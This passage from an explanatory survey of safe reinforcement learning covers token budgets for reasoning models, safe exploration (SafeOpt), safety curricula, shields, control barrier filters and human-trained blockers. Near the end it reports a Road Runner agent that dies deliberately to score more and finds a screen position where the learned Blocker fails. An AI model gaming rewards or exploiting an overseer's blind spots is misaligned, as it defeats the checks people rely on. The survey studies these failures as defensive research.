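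The penalty has to apply only to tokens over the budget. When Liu and colleagues also rewarded the model for every token it saved below the budget, its answers quickly became extremely short and useless.

LACONIC has no tightening schedule, but it may have a similar effect. If λ starts low, an over-long answer is penalized lightly at first, and the penalty rises only while the model keeps exceeding the budget. Hwangbo and colleagues also started with light penalties and raised them over time, but on a fixed schedule.

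Liu and colleagues also compared LACONIC with ThinkPrune-Iter2k, a method that tightens in stages, on four sets of mathematics problems. Starting from DeepScaleR-1.5B, LACONIC averaged 50.3% correct with 2,462 tokens per answer, and ThinkPrune averaged 49.7% with 2,819. Starting from DeepSeek-1.5B, LACONIC averaged 44.6% with 2,914 tokens, and ThinkPrune averaged 43.9% with 3,015. LACONIC scored higher both times by less than a percentage point, and it doesn't require the trainer to choose a schedule. This is only one comparison with one staged method, and it did not include CurLTraC.

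The budgets in those two runs were 2,000 and 1,500 tokens, so LACONIC's test answers exceeded them even on average. The average settled near the budget during training, but the tests used different problems and capped each answer at 32,000 tokens instead of about 4,000. For DeepScaleR, the relative overrun grew as the budget shrank, from 23% at 2,000 tokens to 64% at 1,000. An average budget also lets short answers to easy problems offset long answers to hard ones, as Liu and colleagues intended. This suits an operator who pays for the total number of tokens. The all-or-nothing reward of Tzannetos and colleagues is a closer match for a user whose device cuts off every answer at a fixed length, because each answer has to fit.

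## Can training begin where the rule is already within reach?

If early violations would do harm, the trainer can keep the limit unchanged, start the agent where it can already comply, and let it work outwards from there. This requires the trainer to know something in advance, and the strength of any guarantee depends on how much the trainer knows.

### Widening a safe region

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm for problems such as choosing electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries. Each option x, here a stimulation pattern, has an unknown score f(x), and each trial returns that score plus noise. The algorithm looks for the highest score but must never try an option that scores below a threshold h, because such an option could hurt the patient.

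Without prior knowledge this is hopeless. SafeOpt needs at least one option that the trainer knows to be safe, and it needs similar options to have similar scores:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

Here d(x, x′) is the distance between two options, and L, the Lipschitz constant, is the most the score can change per unit of distance. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts untried options from tried ones, gives a likely range for each score. If l(x) is the lower end of the range for an option x in the safe region, the algorithm adds another option x′ to the region when

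l(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

Suppose a stimulator has settings numbered 1 to 30, the score must not fall below 20, and neighbouring settings differ by at most 4 points. The clinician knows that setting 10 is safe. After a few trials there, the model's estimate of the score is between 30 and 38. Even at 30, the score is 10 points above the threshold, and moving two settings away can lower it by at most 8. Settings 8 to 12 are therefore safe, although nobody has tried the other four. If more trials at setting 10 narrow the range to between 33 and 35, the margin grows to 13 points, which is enough to include settings 7 and 13.

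The next step depends on the scores the agent finds at the edges of the region. If setting 13 scores at least 36, it has a margin of 16 points, which is enough to certify four more settings, up to 17. If the lower bound at setting 7 is only 24, it certifies just setting 6. The region therefore grows more slowly as scores approach the minimum allowed.

Of the safe options that might have the best score or might widen the region, SafeOpt tests the one with the widest range. Setting 10 was worth repeating at first because a true score of 38 would have certified settings as far away as 14.

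In the slot-machine example of Castellano and colleagues, the agent had one accident with every unsafe machine because trying one machine gave no information about the others. Under the smoothness assumption, trying one option does give information about others, so the agent can avoid an unsafe option without trying it. With probability at least 1 − δ, where the trainer chooses δ, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe option and eventually finds an option whose score is within a chosen tolerance of the best it can safely reach.

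The best option the agent can safely reach may not be the best overall. If settings 19 to 22 are painful, the agent will never learn that setting 25 is excellent. To certify 25 as safe from 17, it would need a margin of 32 points at 17, and by the same assumption a margin that large would mean that every setting in between, including 19 to 22, was safe too.

A robot also has to travel to a state before it can test it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extends SafeOpt to this case. Before the agent visits a state, the algorithm checks that the state is safe, that the agent can reach it through safe states, and that the agent can get back.

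They tested this on a digital model of 120 by 70 metres of Martian terrain. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and the algorithm used a limit of 25 degrees to leave a margin. One corner had a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. The algorithm explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations and stayed out of the crater. Without the check for a way back, the rover soon got stuck. Without the safety check, it crossed the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe move. A version that didn't look for states that might widen the region stayed safe but explored only a small part of it.

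However, the rover did not use the settings that the safety proof requires. In the proof, each range extends √β standard deviations either side of the prediction, with

β = 2B + 300 · γ · log³(t/δ)

where t counts the measurements, γ describes how much they can reveal about f, and B limits how complicated f can be. Even for the first measurement, with γ = 1 and δ = 5%, √β is about 90. Turchetta and colleagues set β to 2, or about 1.4 standard deviations, and tuned the model so that the rover was both safe and able to explore. Its clean record on one map is encouraging, but the theorem does not cover it.

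The assumptions are also hard to check. If the score can really fall by 8 points per setting, then setting 7 might score as low as 9 when the algorithm declares it safe. B is no easier to choose. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that there is no known way to derive B from ordinary engineering knowledge, and that an invalid value led to significant safety violations in numerical experiments. Fiedler and Menn (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, offer a variant that doesn't need B but still relies on L. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead uses data to estimate the norm that B is meant to bound, with a safety guarantee, and notes that L is about as hard to estimate as that norm. So these methods avoid the first accident only if someone already has a sound idea of how abruptly safe options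 can turn into dangerous ones.

### Safe tasks before rewarding ones

A trainer who can't say how smoothly danger changes can still choose which tasks the agent sees first. An agent learning to drive, for example, could start on a road without cars or pedestrians. *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Koprulu, Simão et al., 2025) presents Safe Curriculum Generation (SCG), a method that automates this choice.

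They measure safety during training by constraint violation regret:

regret = the sum over all training episodes of max(0, C − d)

where C is the expected cost of the current policy, averaged over the tasks in use at that point, and d is the limit. With a limit of 1, four episodes with expected costs of 3, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5 give a regret of 2 + 0.5 + 0 + 0 = 2.5. Good behaviour later on does not cancel an earlier violation. But the measure covers only the tasks used in training, so an agent could keep it at zero by never leaving the easy ones.

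SCG builds on CURROT, a 2022 method by Klink and colleagues. CURROT moves the training tasks towards the target tasks as fast as it can while the agent still earns enough reward on them, and it ignores cost. In a simple maze, the agent starts at the bottom left, the target goals are along the top, and a hazardous area lies in between. CURROT moves the practice goals straight across the hazards, so the agent can either drive through the hazards to reach a goal or stay out and fail.

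SCG adds a cap on the expected cost of each practice task and works in three phases. It first favours tasks with low cost, until the median cost among its stored successful tasks falls below the cap. It then favours tasks with high reward until the median reward is high enough. Finally, it moves towards the target tasks, keeping those on which the agent meets both standards. In the maze, it moves the goals up a safe corridor on the right. Early goals also count as reached from some distance away, so the agent can sometimes reach a goal inside the hazardous area without entering that area.

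Koprulu and colleagues compared the methods in the maze and in two more realistic simulations, one where a car drives to a goal and another where a robot pushes a box to a goal. All methods trained the agent with PPO-Lagrangian, and the cost limit was zero. Cost is never negative, so an average of zero requires practically every episode to be free of violations, which makes this a hard constraint.

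| Task | CURROT | SCG |
|---|---|---|
| Maze (10 runs) | Zero final cost and 100% success, but high regret | Equally good final policy with lower regret |
| Goal (5 runs) | Zero final cost, but lower success | Zero final cost and the highest success |
| Push (5 runs) | Zero final cost and success close to SCG's, but less consistent and with high regret | Zero final cost, the highest success and lower regret |

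Among the methods that ended with zero cost and the highest success, SCG had the lowest regret in all three tasks. In the maze, training directly on the target tasks had the lowest regret of all the methods, but it did not reliably produce a good policy. Koprulu and colleagues suggest that the agent may have become too conservative, much like the agents that stayed on the riverbank. Two variants of CURROT that took cost into account also matched or beat SCG's regret in the maze, but their success rates varied from run to run.

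In the push task, removing both of SCG's first two phases produced the highest regret and lowered the final success rate. Removing only the safety-first phase left the median final cost at zero, but several runs produced policies that were unsafe on the target tasks. Removing only the reward phase kept regret low and slowed learning slightly. The runs are few, but they suggest that putting safe tasks first can affect the finished policy as well as the number of violations during training.

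SCG does not guarantee a limit on total violations, and it depends on the tasks it starts with. If those are unsafe, it may need several rounds to find safer ones. The agent also takes longer to become safe on the target tasks, because SCG waits for it to behave safely on the easier ones.

### Generating the cases that need practice

SCG can only choose from tasks the designer has described in advance, by the position of the goal and how close the agent has to get. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) generate training situations from the agent's own experience. They assume that every initial state is safe and try to make the policy reliably behave well in a wider region around those states.

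The agent first trains a policy with ordinary PPO for 100,000 episodes. Then 1,000 sample runs are used to draw two boundaries around the initial states, one cautious and one generous, between which the policy's behaviour is uncertain. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses states and can generate similar ones, produces examples from this uncertain zone. The agent then trains for another 100,000 episodes from starting points likely to lead into the zone.

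The sample runs also give lower and upper bounds on the probability that the policy breaks the rule. The table shows these bounds for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and CartPole, a task in which a cart must keep a pole upright.

| | After the first phase | After practice in the uncertain zone | After more ordinary PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 11% to 41% | 9% to 18% | 20% to 45% |
| CartPole | 21% to 48% | 10% to 15% | 21% to 43% |

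The targeted practice narrowed the bounds much more than further PPO training did, and the agents also earned more reward. A competing method that trains agents on increasingly difficult disturbances came close, with bounds of 9% to 24% on Ant and 10% to 19% on CartPole.

This helps a trainer assess a policy's safety, but it does not make training safe. The first phase is unprotected, and the second deliberately takes the agent to places where it may fail. An upper bound of 15% or 18% is far from a hard constraint. The method should therefore be used in a simulator, where it can expose weaknesses before anyone uses the policy.

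### Starting with a smaller budget

*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) presents Simmer, a method that starts with a limit stricter than the final one and loosens it during training, rather than starting with a relaxed limit. In the Safety Gym tests, the limit rose from 10 to 25 in steps of 5.

Simmer also shows the agent how much of its budget is left. This number, the safety state z, equals the limit d at the start of an episode and changes after each step:

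new z = (z − cost of the step) / γ_c

The discount factor for costs, γ_c, can be 1, in which case z is the unspent budget. An agent needs this information if two routes cross inside a hazardous area. Suppose it has a budget of 10 and could leave the crossing by a short way that costs 2 or a more rewarding way that costs 6. Both are within budget if it has spent 3 so far, but only the short one is if it has spent 7. Without z, the agent can't tell these two cases apart.

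Simmer starts with a strict limit because learners overshoot. Sootla and colleagues observed that lower cost limits usually led to smaller bursts of cost early in training, perhaps because the agent quickly learns which actions are extremely unsafe. If the final limit is 25, an agent that aims for 10 and overshoots by 10 stays within it, but one that aims for 25 and overshoots by the same amount reaches 35. If the four stages are equally long, the limit averages 17.5 over training, 30% less than the final limit. The linear relaxation for the rescue workers averaged three times the final limit. That gives the agent more room to discover the task, whereas Simmer leaves a margin for error while the agent learns the rule.

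This works only if the agent can do the task under every limit on the schedule, an assumption Sootla and colleagues make. The river crossing takes at least five tiles, so a starting limit of three would make it impossible. A strict start suits tasks with a safe but less rewarding solution, from which the agent can move on to riskier ones.

The schedule can respond to the agent. Simmer raises the limit when cost is well below it and lowers it again when cost is well above it. One version makes these adjustments with an industrial-style controller that follows a preset schedule, and another learns when to move between preset limits.

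In a pendulum swing-up task where every episode must stay within the limit, both versions of Simmer had fewer violating episodes than the same learner under a fixed limit. In Safety Gym, where the limit applied to average cost, Simmer earned about as much reward as the strong learner it was built on and generally had lower costs during training. It needed more training data because it effectively learns a series of safe policies instead of one.

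Some of the improvement came from the safety state alone. On the pendulum with an average limit, adding z to PPO-Lagrangian almost eliminated violations, so there was little left for a schedule to improve. *Spend Smart, Learn Fast*, a student project by Rayan, de los Santos Verrijp and colleagues, compared strict-to-loose and loose-to-strict schedules directly, with mixed results.

Simmer also had an initial burst of violations. A lower starting budget only reduced the burst, and Sootla and colleagues see no way to eliminate it without further assumptions about the environment.

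### What a known safe policy guarantees

One such assumption is that the trainer already has a policy that satisfies the rule by a margin. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, analyzed how much this helps in tasks with finite numbers of states and actions. They measure performance by reward regret, which is how much less total reward the agent earns over K episodes than the best compliant policy would. Earlier algorithms kept reward regret to roughly √K, but their total violation could also grow as √K.

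Let c₀ be the expected cost of the known policy, which must be below the limit d. The algorithm runs this policy repeatedly and uses the data to estimate the cost of every policy pessimistically, adding a large margin wherever it has little data. Once the pessimistic estimate for the known policy drops below the midpoint between c₀ and d, the algorithm starts to explore. From then on, it runs the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is at most d. With probability at least 1 − δ, it never runs a policy whose expected cost exceeds d, and reward regret grows only as √K.

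The known policy can be useless, such as waiting on the riverbank, because a limit on average cost still allows rare experiments. Suppose that waiting costs nothing, the limit is 5, and an untried route could cost at most 100. The agent can take that route in one episode out of twenty and be sure of meeting the limit on average. It estimates reward optimistically, which favours untried routes, so it does not stay on the bank for good. But "zero violation" here refers only to expected cost, so a single episode can still cost as much as 100.

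The guarantee costs more when the known policy has little room to spare. The main term of the reward regret contains the factor 1/(d − c₀), so halving the gap between the known cost and the limit doubles it. The initial period can also be very long. For S states, A actions and H steps per episode, with a gap of 1 or less, the bound on its length grows as

H⁴S³A / (d − c₀)²

Even for a small task with ten states, four actions, ten steps and a gap of 1, the worst-case bound is 40 million episodes, before constants and logarithmic factors. The algorithm may need far fewer, but the bound guarantees little about training runs of realistic length.

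If the trainer knows that a strictly safe policy exists and how far it stays below the limit, but not which policy it is, the guarantee weakens. A second algorithm keeps the total violation below a constant, however long training lasts, and reward regret again grows as √K. It subtracts a safety margin from the limit and shrinks the margin roughly in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the episode number. The tightened limit therefore starts strict and loosens, as in Simmer. At first the margin may be so large that no policy can satisfy the tightened limit, and the agent violates the real limit in some of these early episodes.

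That constant is less reassuring because of how Liu and colleagues count violations. They add up C − d over all episodes and replace the total with zero only if it is negative, so an episode below the limit can cancel an earlier one above it. If an agent exceeds the limit by 3 in each of ten episodes and then stays 0.1 below it for 300 episodes, its total violation is zero by this count and 30 by that of Koprulu and colleagues. Cancelling makes sense for a resource such as fuel, where later savings can make up for early overuse, but not for injuries, which later safe episodes can't undo.

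## Can a computed guard enforce the rule during learning?

If an accident can't be remedied, someone or something has to check each action before the agent takes it. A guard does this outside the policy, so it works from the first episode. If the trainer has a formal statement of the rule and a model of how the environment can respond, a computer can work out in advance which actions to forbid. A guard computed this way is called a shield.

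### From a written rule to a set of safe actions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains the construction with a 100-litre hot-water tank. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy, but it doesn't know how the heater's energy use depends on the water level. The tank must never run dry or overflow. To limit wear, the valve must also stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change.

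The trainer first writes the rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "always" and X means "at the next step", here one second later. Part of the rule is:

G(level > 0) and G(level < 100)

G((open and X closed) → (XX closed and XXX closed))

Under the second line, a valve that is open now and closed a second later must stay closed for the two seconds after that. A matching line covers opening. A program translates these formulas into an automaton, which follows events as they happen and enters an error state as soon as something breaks the rule.

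The next component is an abstraction, a simplified model of what the environment can do. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and users draw off between 0 and 1. The abstraction can leave out the heater and all probabilities, but it must include every way the water level in the real tank might change.

The program then combines the automaton and the abstraction into a game, which has 602 states for the tank. The first player sets the valve, and the second chooses any change in level that the abstraction permits. The program works backwards from the error states, marking every state from which the second player can force an error, until it finds no more. From each unmarked state, at least one action is certain to lead to another unmarked state, so the first player can keep the rule forever. The shield allows all such actions and no others.

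We can check the result for the tank by hand. Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow, which adds 6 litres in the worst case. From 93 litres the level reaches at most 99, but from 94 it could reach 100, so the shield forbids opening above 93. Closing the valve commits the agent to three seconds without inflow, which can lower the level by 3 litres. The shield therefore keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4 litres. At 94 litres the tank is still within its limits, so a guard that checked only the current level would act too late.

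Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield built this way forbids an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, it could then lead to a violation whatever the agent did next. In their tank experiment, agents found an optimal policy with or without the shield, but much sooner with it. In a driving simulation, the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed.

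### Before or after the agent chooses

A shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterward, by replacing the chosen action if it is unsafe. Both methods prevent the same violations, but they affect learning differently.

With a list, the agent's probabilities for forbidden actions drop to zero and the rest grow to fill the gap. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, write this as

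shielded π(a|s) = π(a|s) / Z for each allowed action a

where Z is the total probability that the policy gives to allowed actions in state s. If the policy gives three actions 50%, 30% and 20%, and the shield forbids the first, the other two rise to 60% and 40%. For the learner, this is an ordinary task with fewer actions, so the usual proofs that learning converges still apply. The agent may need to observe the shield's state as well as its surroundings. In the tank, for instance, the allowed actions depend on how long ago the valve last moved.

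Replacing actions works with any learning algorithm, and even with a policy that no longer learns. But during training, the reward comes from an action the agent didn't propose, so the trainer must decide how to assign it. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options. The trainer can give the proposed action a negative reward, called an intervention penalty, which teaches the agent that the action is bad without letting it happen. Alternatively, the trainer can give the proposed action the reward that the replacement earned. At 95 litres, "open" then earns whatever "stay closed" earns, so the agent has no reason to stop proposing it, and unsafe proposals may well become part of the best policy. Even the penalty doesn't guarantee that unsafe proposals disappear, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield in place after training in both cases.

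A learner that is not told when the shield replaces its actions also updates its policy as if it had chosen every executed action itself, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) points out. If the policy proposes a forbidden action 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, the shield makes the safe action happen every time, but the update still treats it as an action chosen with 10% probability. The paper proposes building the safety calculation into the policy in a differentiable form, so that each update takes the shield into account.

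The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. One update can then cover several of the listed actions. In a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no intervention penalty found the best path. The others settled on worse ones. This is a single small task, but it suggests that penalizing the agent for unsafe proposals that the shield blocks can hurt performance.

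### Correcting a continuous action

A robot's speed or steering angle can take any value in a range, so a list of safe actions is impractical. A safety filter instead changes the proposed action as little as it can. It relies on a function h of the state x that is at least zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. If h satisfies the condition below, control engineers call it a control barrier function. At every moment, some available action must keep

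rate of change of h ≥ −α · h(x)

where α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. Far from danger h is large, so it may fall quickly. At the boundary h is zero, so it may not fall at all. A system that starts with h ≥ 0 and always obeys the condition stays safe, as *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) restates the standard result. The filter solves

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² over all available actions u that satisfy the condition

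where u_policy is the action that the policy proposes.

Suppose a robot controls its velocity directly and its distance h from a pillar is 0.5 metres. If α is 1 per second, the distance may shrink by at most αh = 0.5 metres per second. If the policy proposes moving towards the pillar at 1.0 m/s and sideways at 0.6 m/s, the filter reduces the approach speed to 0.5 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. Stopping would also be safe, but it would change the velocity by about 1.17 m/s instead of 0.5 m/s. With α = 4 per second, the robot could approach at up to 2 m/s and the filter would change nothing, so α determines how late the robot may brake.

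Computer-controlled robots act at intervals, for which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends a step-by-step version of the condition. In the form used by Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*,

h(next state) ≥ ρ · h(current state)

with ρ between 0 and 1. If the robot chooses a velocity ten times a second and ρ is 0.9, the gap of 50 centimetres can shrink to no less than 45 after one step and about 17 after ten. Yang and colleagues also prove that the simpler continuous formula works in a simulator, apart from an error that vanishes as the time step shrinks. They consider steps of a hundredth of a second or less short enough. Their filter acts only during training, because they want a policy that can do without it.

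The filter may have no solution when the safety condition conflicts with the limits of the machine's motors or brakes, a problem Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. For example, a car travelling at 10 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop. If h measures only the distance to a wall, it is still 8, a safe value, when the car is 8 metres away, although no action can prevent the crash. Subtracting the stopping distance from h gives −2, which correctly classes the state as unsafe. Similarly, the safety game marks states from which an error is unavoidable, even if it has not happened yet.

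A filter can also keep a robot safe but stop it from reaching its goal. If the goal is directly behind the pillar, the policy commands the robot to move straight ahead, and the filter slows it until it stops in front of the pillar. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) warns that filters can create several such resting points and that some of them attract the system from nearby states. The constrained learners on the riverbank also froze, but here the filter causes the freezing, and more training of the same policy under the same filter may not fix it.

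### When every action carries some risk

The tank's shield forbids any action that could lead to an error. In an environment with real randomness, this can rule out nearly every action. A probabilistic shield therefore estimates how likely each action is to end in a violation, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards, and forbids only the actions whose risk is too high.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, set the threshold relative to the safest action available. An action passes if

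δ · risk of the action ≤ risk of the safest action

With δ = 0.5 and a safest action that carries a 2% risk, the shield allows any action with a risk of up to 4%. With δ = 1 it allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows every action. The safest action always passes, so the agent always has a move. If the agent's score stops improving, the shield can lower δ to allow more actions, then raise it again once the agent makes progress.

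They tested the shield on Pac-Man, in which the agent collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. The shield looked ten steps ahead. The table gives averages over 300 training games.

| Maze size and ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without | Games won with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one ghost | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
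| 17 × 10, three ghosts | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The shield raised the score in every maze, but it hardly helped the agent win against three or four ghosts. Several ghosts can gradually surround Pac-Man, and by the time the danger is ten steps away, there may be no way out. Computing the shield for the largest maze took about six hours, even though Jansen and colleagues left the dots out of the safety model. Including them would have given one of their mazes about 10^50 states instead of 10^12.

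An absolute threshold, such as "no action with a risk above 5%", is easier to interpret. In some states, however, no action meets it, and the shield in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) then allows only the least risky actions. This is sensible, but it means the threshold isn't guaranteed to hold in every state.

A limit on each action's risk also does not limit the risk of the whole episode. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a three-step example. At each of the first two steps, the agent can choose a harmless move or one with a 10% chance of disaster. At the third, it has to take a 10% chance. A 20% limit allows the risky move at the first step, because if the agent then chooses the harmless move, the total risk is 10% plus 90% of the final 10%, or 19%. The limit allows the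 risky move at the second step for the same reason. An agent that takes both risky moves has a 27.1% chance of disaster.

A better threshold would not remove the difficulty. In a simple example, a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe action and one that is certain to cause disaster, and the rule tolerates a 50% chance of disaster. A policy that chooses disaster in only one room complies, but one that chooses it in both does not. When the agent is in the first room, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the second, so it must either block some policies that comply or permit some that do not. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can avoid both errors on every task when the tolerated probability is strictly between 0 and 1. At zero tolerance, however, the classical shield is both safe and as permissive as possible.

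Their own shield favours safety. It starts by allowing only the safest actions and records what the agent proposes. Between episodes, it permits a proposed choice if even the riskiest policy it would then allow stays within the overall limit. The shield blocks a new choice the first time the agent proposes it, and the order of proposals affects which ones it eventually permits.

### Shielded and unshielded training in MiniGrid

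Pranger and Könighofer compared training with and without shields in MiniGrid, a widely used set of small grid worlds, after adding slippery floors and moving opponents. Shielding is little used in reinforcement learning, which they attribute to the expertise needed to write models and connect the tools. Their software generates the model from the grid's description and gives the learner, a version of PPO, the list of safe actions. They ran each setting five times.

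In one grid, the agent had to pass a lava field on tiles where it could slip. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. With risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, the shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and had few accidents. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward, but it fell into the lava throughout training.

The other grid contained a patrolling opponent. The shield's model assumed that the opponent would do whatever was worst for the agent, and the threshold was zero. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and stayed away from the opponent. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent, and its reward stayed low. Besides preventing accidents, the shield let the agent concentrate on reaching the goal, because the agent no longer had to learn from its own failures how to avoid the opponent.

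These conditions favour a shield. The software derived the model from the same description that defined the grid, so the two were guaranteed to match. The method also has to store every state of the model individually, which limits it to small environments for now.

### What the proof leaves out

Outside a grid world, someone has to supply the model, and a mistake in it can void the guarantee without any visible sign. If a worn valve lets in 3 litres per second instead of 2, opening it at 93 litres can bring the tank to 102, and the shield would still allow it. In Alshiekh and colleagues' game, the player controlling the valve wins whenever the environment departs from the abstraction, because the shield only has to work in environments that match its model. Jansen and colleagues estimated the ghosts' behaviour from observations in smaller mazes, so their risk figures hold only as far as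 the ghosts keep behaving that way.

Errors in the other direction are less dangerous but can make the agent perform worse. If the abstraction includes events that never happen, the shield blocks safe actions, perhaps including the best ones.

The written rule can also be incomplete. Alshiekh and colleagues shielded an agent in the Atari game *Seaquest*, where a submarine rescues divers while avoiding or destroying other objects. The rule required the submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out and forbade it to surface without divers while it still had enough. The shielded agent never broke this rule and scored about the same as it did without the shield. But the rule did not cover collisions, so the shield did not prevent them.

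### Learning the model while exploring

A trainer without a model can keep a list of known mistakes. Shperberg and colleagues (2022) added such a list to PPO. When an action proves catastrophic, the algorithm records the action and the state and never allows that combination again. As with the slot machines in the first section, each mistake has to happen once. They tested the method in a grid where hidden lava occasionally covered some tiles, with a penalty of 1,000 for stepping on lava and a reward of 10 for reaching the goal. Their agent was the only one to learn the best policy consistently, while two risk-averse learners almost stopped moving. When ten agents shared one list, they learned about ten times faster than with separate lists.

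The method needs a limited number of distinct states and a reliable way to identify the action that caused each accident. That action can be hard to identify. If an agent enters a corridor whose only exit is a cliff, the mistake was entering the corridor, perhaps a hundred steps before the fall. A safety game would find that mistake by working backwards, but it requires a model of the environment.

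*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that starts with the states that can follow each action, but not their probabilities. As the agent explores, the algorithm counts the outcomes and uses them to set a lower and an upper bound on each probability. Every 1,000 episodes, it computes a new shield from these bounds. If an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower figure and allows it.

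The experiments covered five simulated environments, with 100 runs of each configuration. In most environments, the learned shield allowed about as many violations during training as a shield given the true probabilities. But shielding could greatly reduce reward. In a task called gravity, where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, the final unshielded policy earned about 30 points but crashed in 99% of episodes. The policy shielded using the true probabilities earned about 20 points and was unsafe in 4.5% of episodes. With learned probabilities, the shielded policy was similarly safe but earned only about 8 points.

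How many steps the shield looked ahead mattered a great deal. In the crossroads task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. The table shows the final policy's reward and how often its episodes were unsafe.

| Steps looked ahead | Crossroads reward | Crossroads unsafe | Gravity reward | Gravity unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.6 | 40% | 24.6 | 47% |
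| 25 | 9.6 | 40% | 22.2 | 22% |
| 75 | 9.6 | 40% | 13.6 | 7% |
| 100 | 5.1 | 0% | 8.3 | 4% |
| 200 | 5.1 | 0% | 1.2 | 1.5% |

In the crossroads task, looking 75 steps ahead was no better than looking 6 steps ahead, because the agent still chose the dangerous road. Looking 100 steps ahead removed the risk completely. The gravity task has no such threshold, and each increase in lookahead reduces the reward somewhat.

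A strict shield, like a very low cap on risk, can also block the experience that would justify loosening it. If it blocks an untested action because the bounds are still wide, the bounds never narrow. Brorholt and colleagues found that agents confined to permitted actions eventually stopped trying new ones, and in two environments they missed better routes. Caution didn't always make the final policy safer either. In a task that involved avoiding another aircraft, the agent settled early on a mediocre route. The shield then kept it there because the alternatives, being less familiar, looked riskier.

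The proposed remedy is to let the agent ignore the shield in 5% of its steps and pick an action at random. In an episode of 100 steps, that means about five unchecked actions. This is reasonable if an occasional violation is harmful but tolerable. If even one is unacceptable, the shield needs a better model, or someone has to judge each unfamiliar action before the agent tries it.

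## Can a person or an automated teacher step in instead?

When nobody can write down a model of the environment, a person who recognises danger on sight can act as the guard. Safety drivers do this in tests of self-driving cars. But an agent may need tens of millions of steps to learn a task, far more than anyone can watch. Most research on human guards is therefore about getting the same protection with less human time.

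### Four and a half hours of blocking

Saunders and colleagues tried human intervention on three Atari games. An untrained agent plays a slowed-down version of the game while a person watches every frame. When the agent proposes a catastrophic action, the person sends a safe action to the game instead, and the agent receives an intervention penalty. The computer records every proposed action, the state in which the agent proposed it, and whether the person blocked it. After 4.5 hours the person stops, and a neural network called the Blocker learns from these records to predict which actions the person would have blocked. The Blocker then replaces the person for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, with the game running at full speed.

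The Blocker scores each action and blocks those that score above a threshold. Because a missed catastrophe is much worse than a false alarm, the threshold can start so low that the Blocker stops many harmless actions, then rise until the agent can learn the game.

Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose some outcomes to treat as catastrophic. In Pong, a form of table tennis, the agent's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level, which mostly means avoiding the coyote that chases it. A last-moment correction is enough to prevent each of these outcomes, so the overseer doesn't have to be good at the game.

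Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With it, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate dropped from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

Road Runner was harder partly because the agent could score more by dying. Losing a life at the right moment let it repeat part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. An early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare for about 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to run along the top edge of the screen to the corner and wait there for the coyote. That position looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, and the death rate rose almost to its level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which reduced the average death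 rate by a factor of 20.

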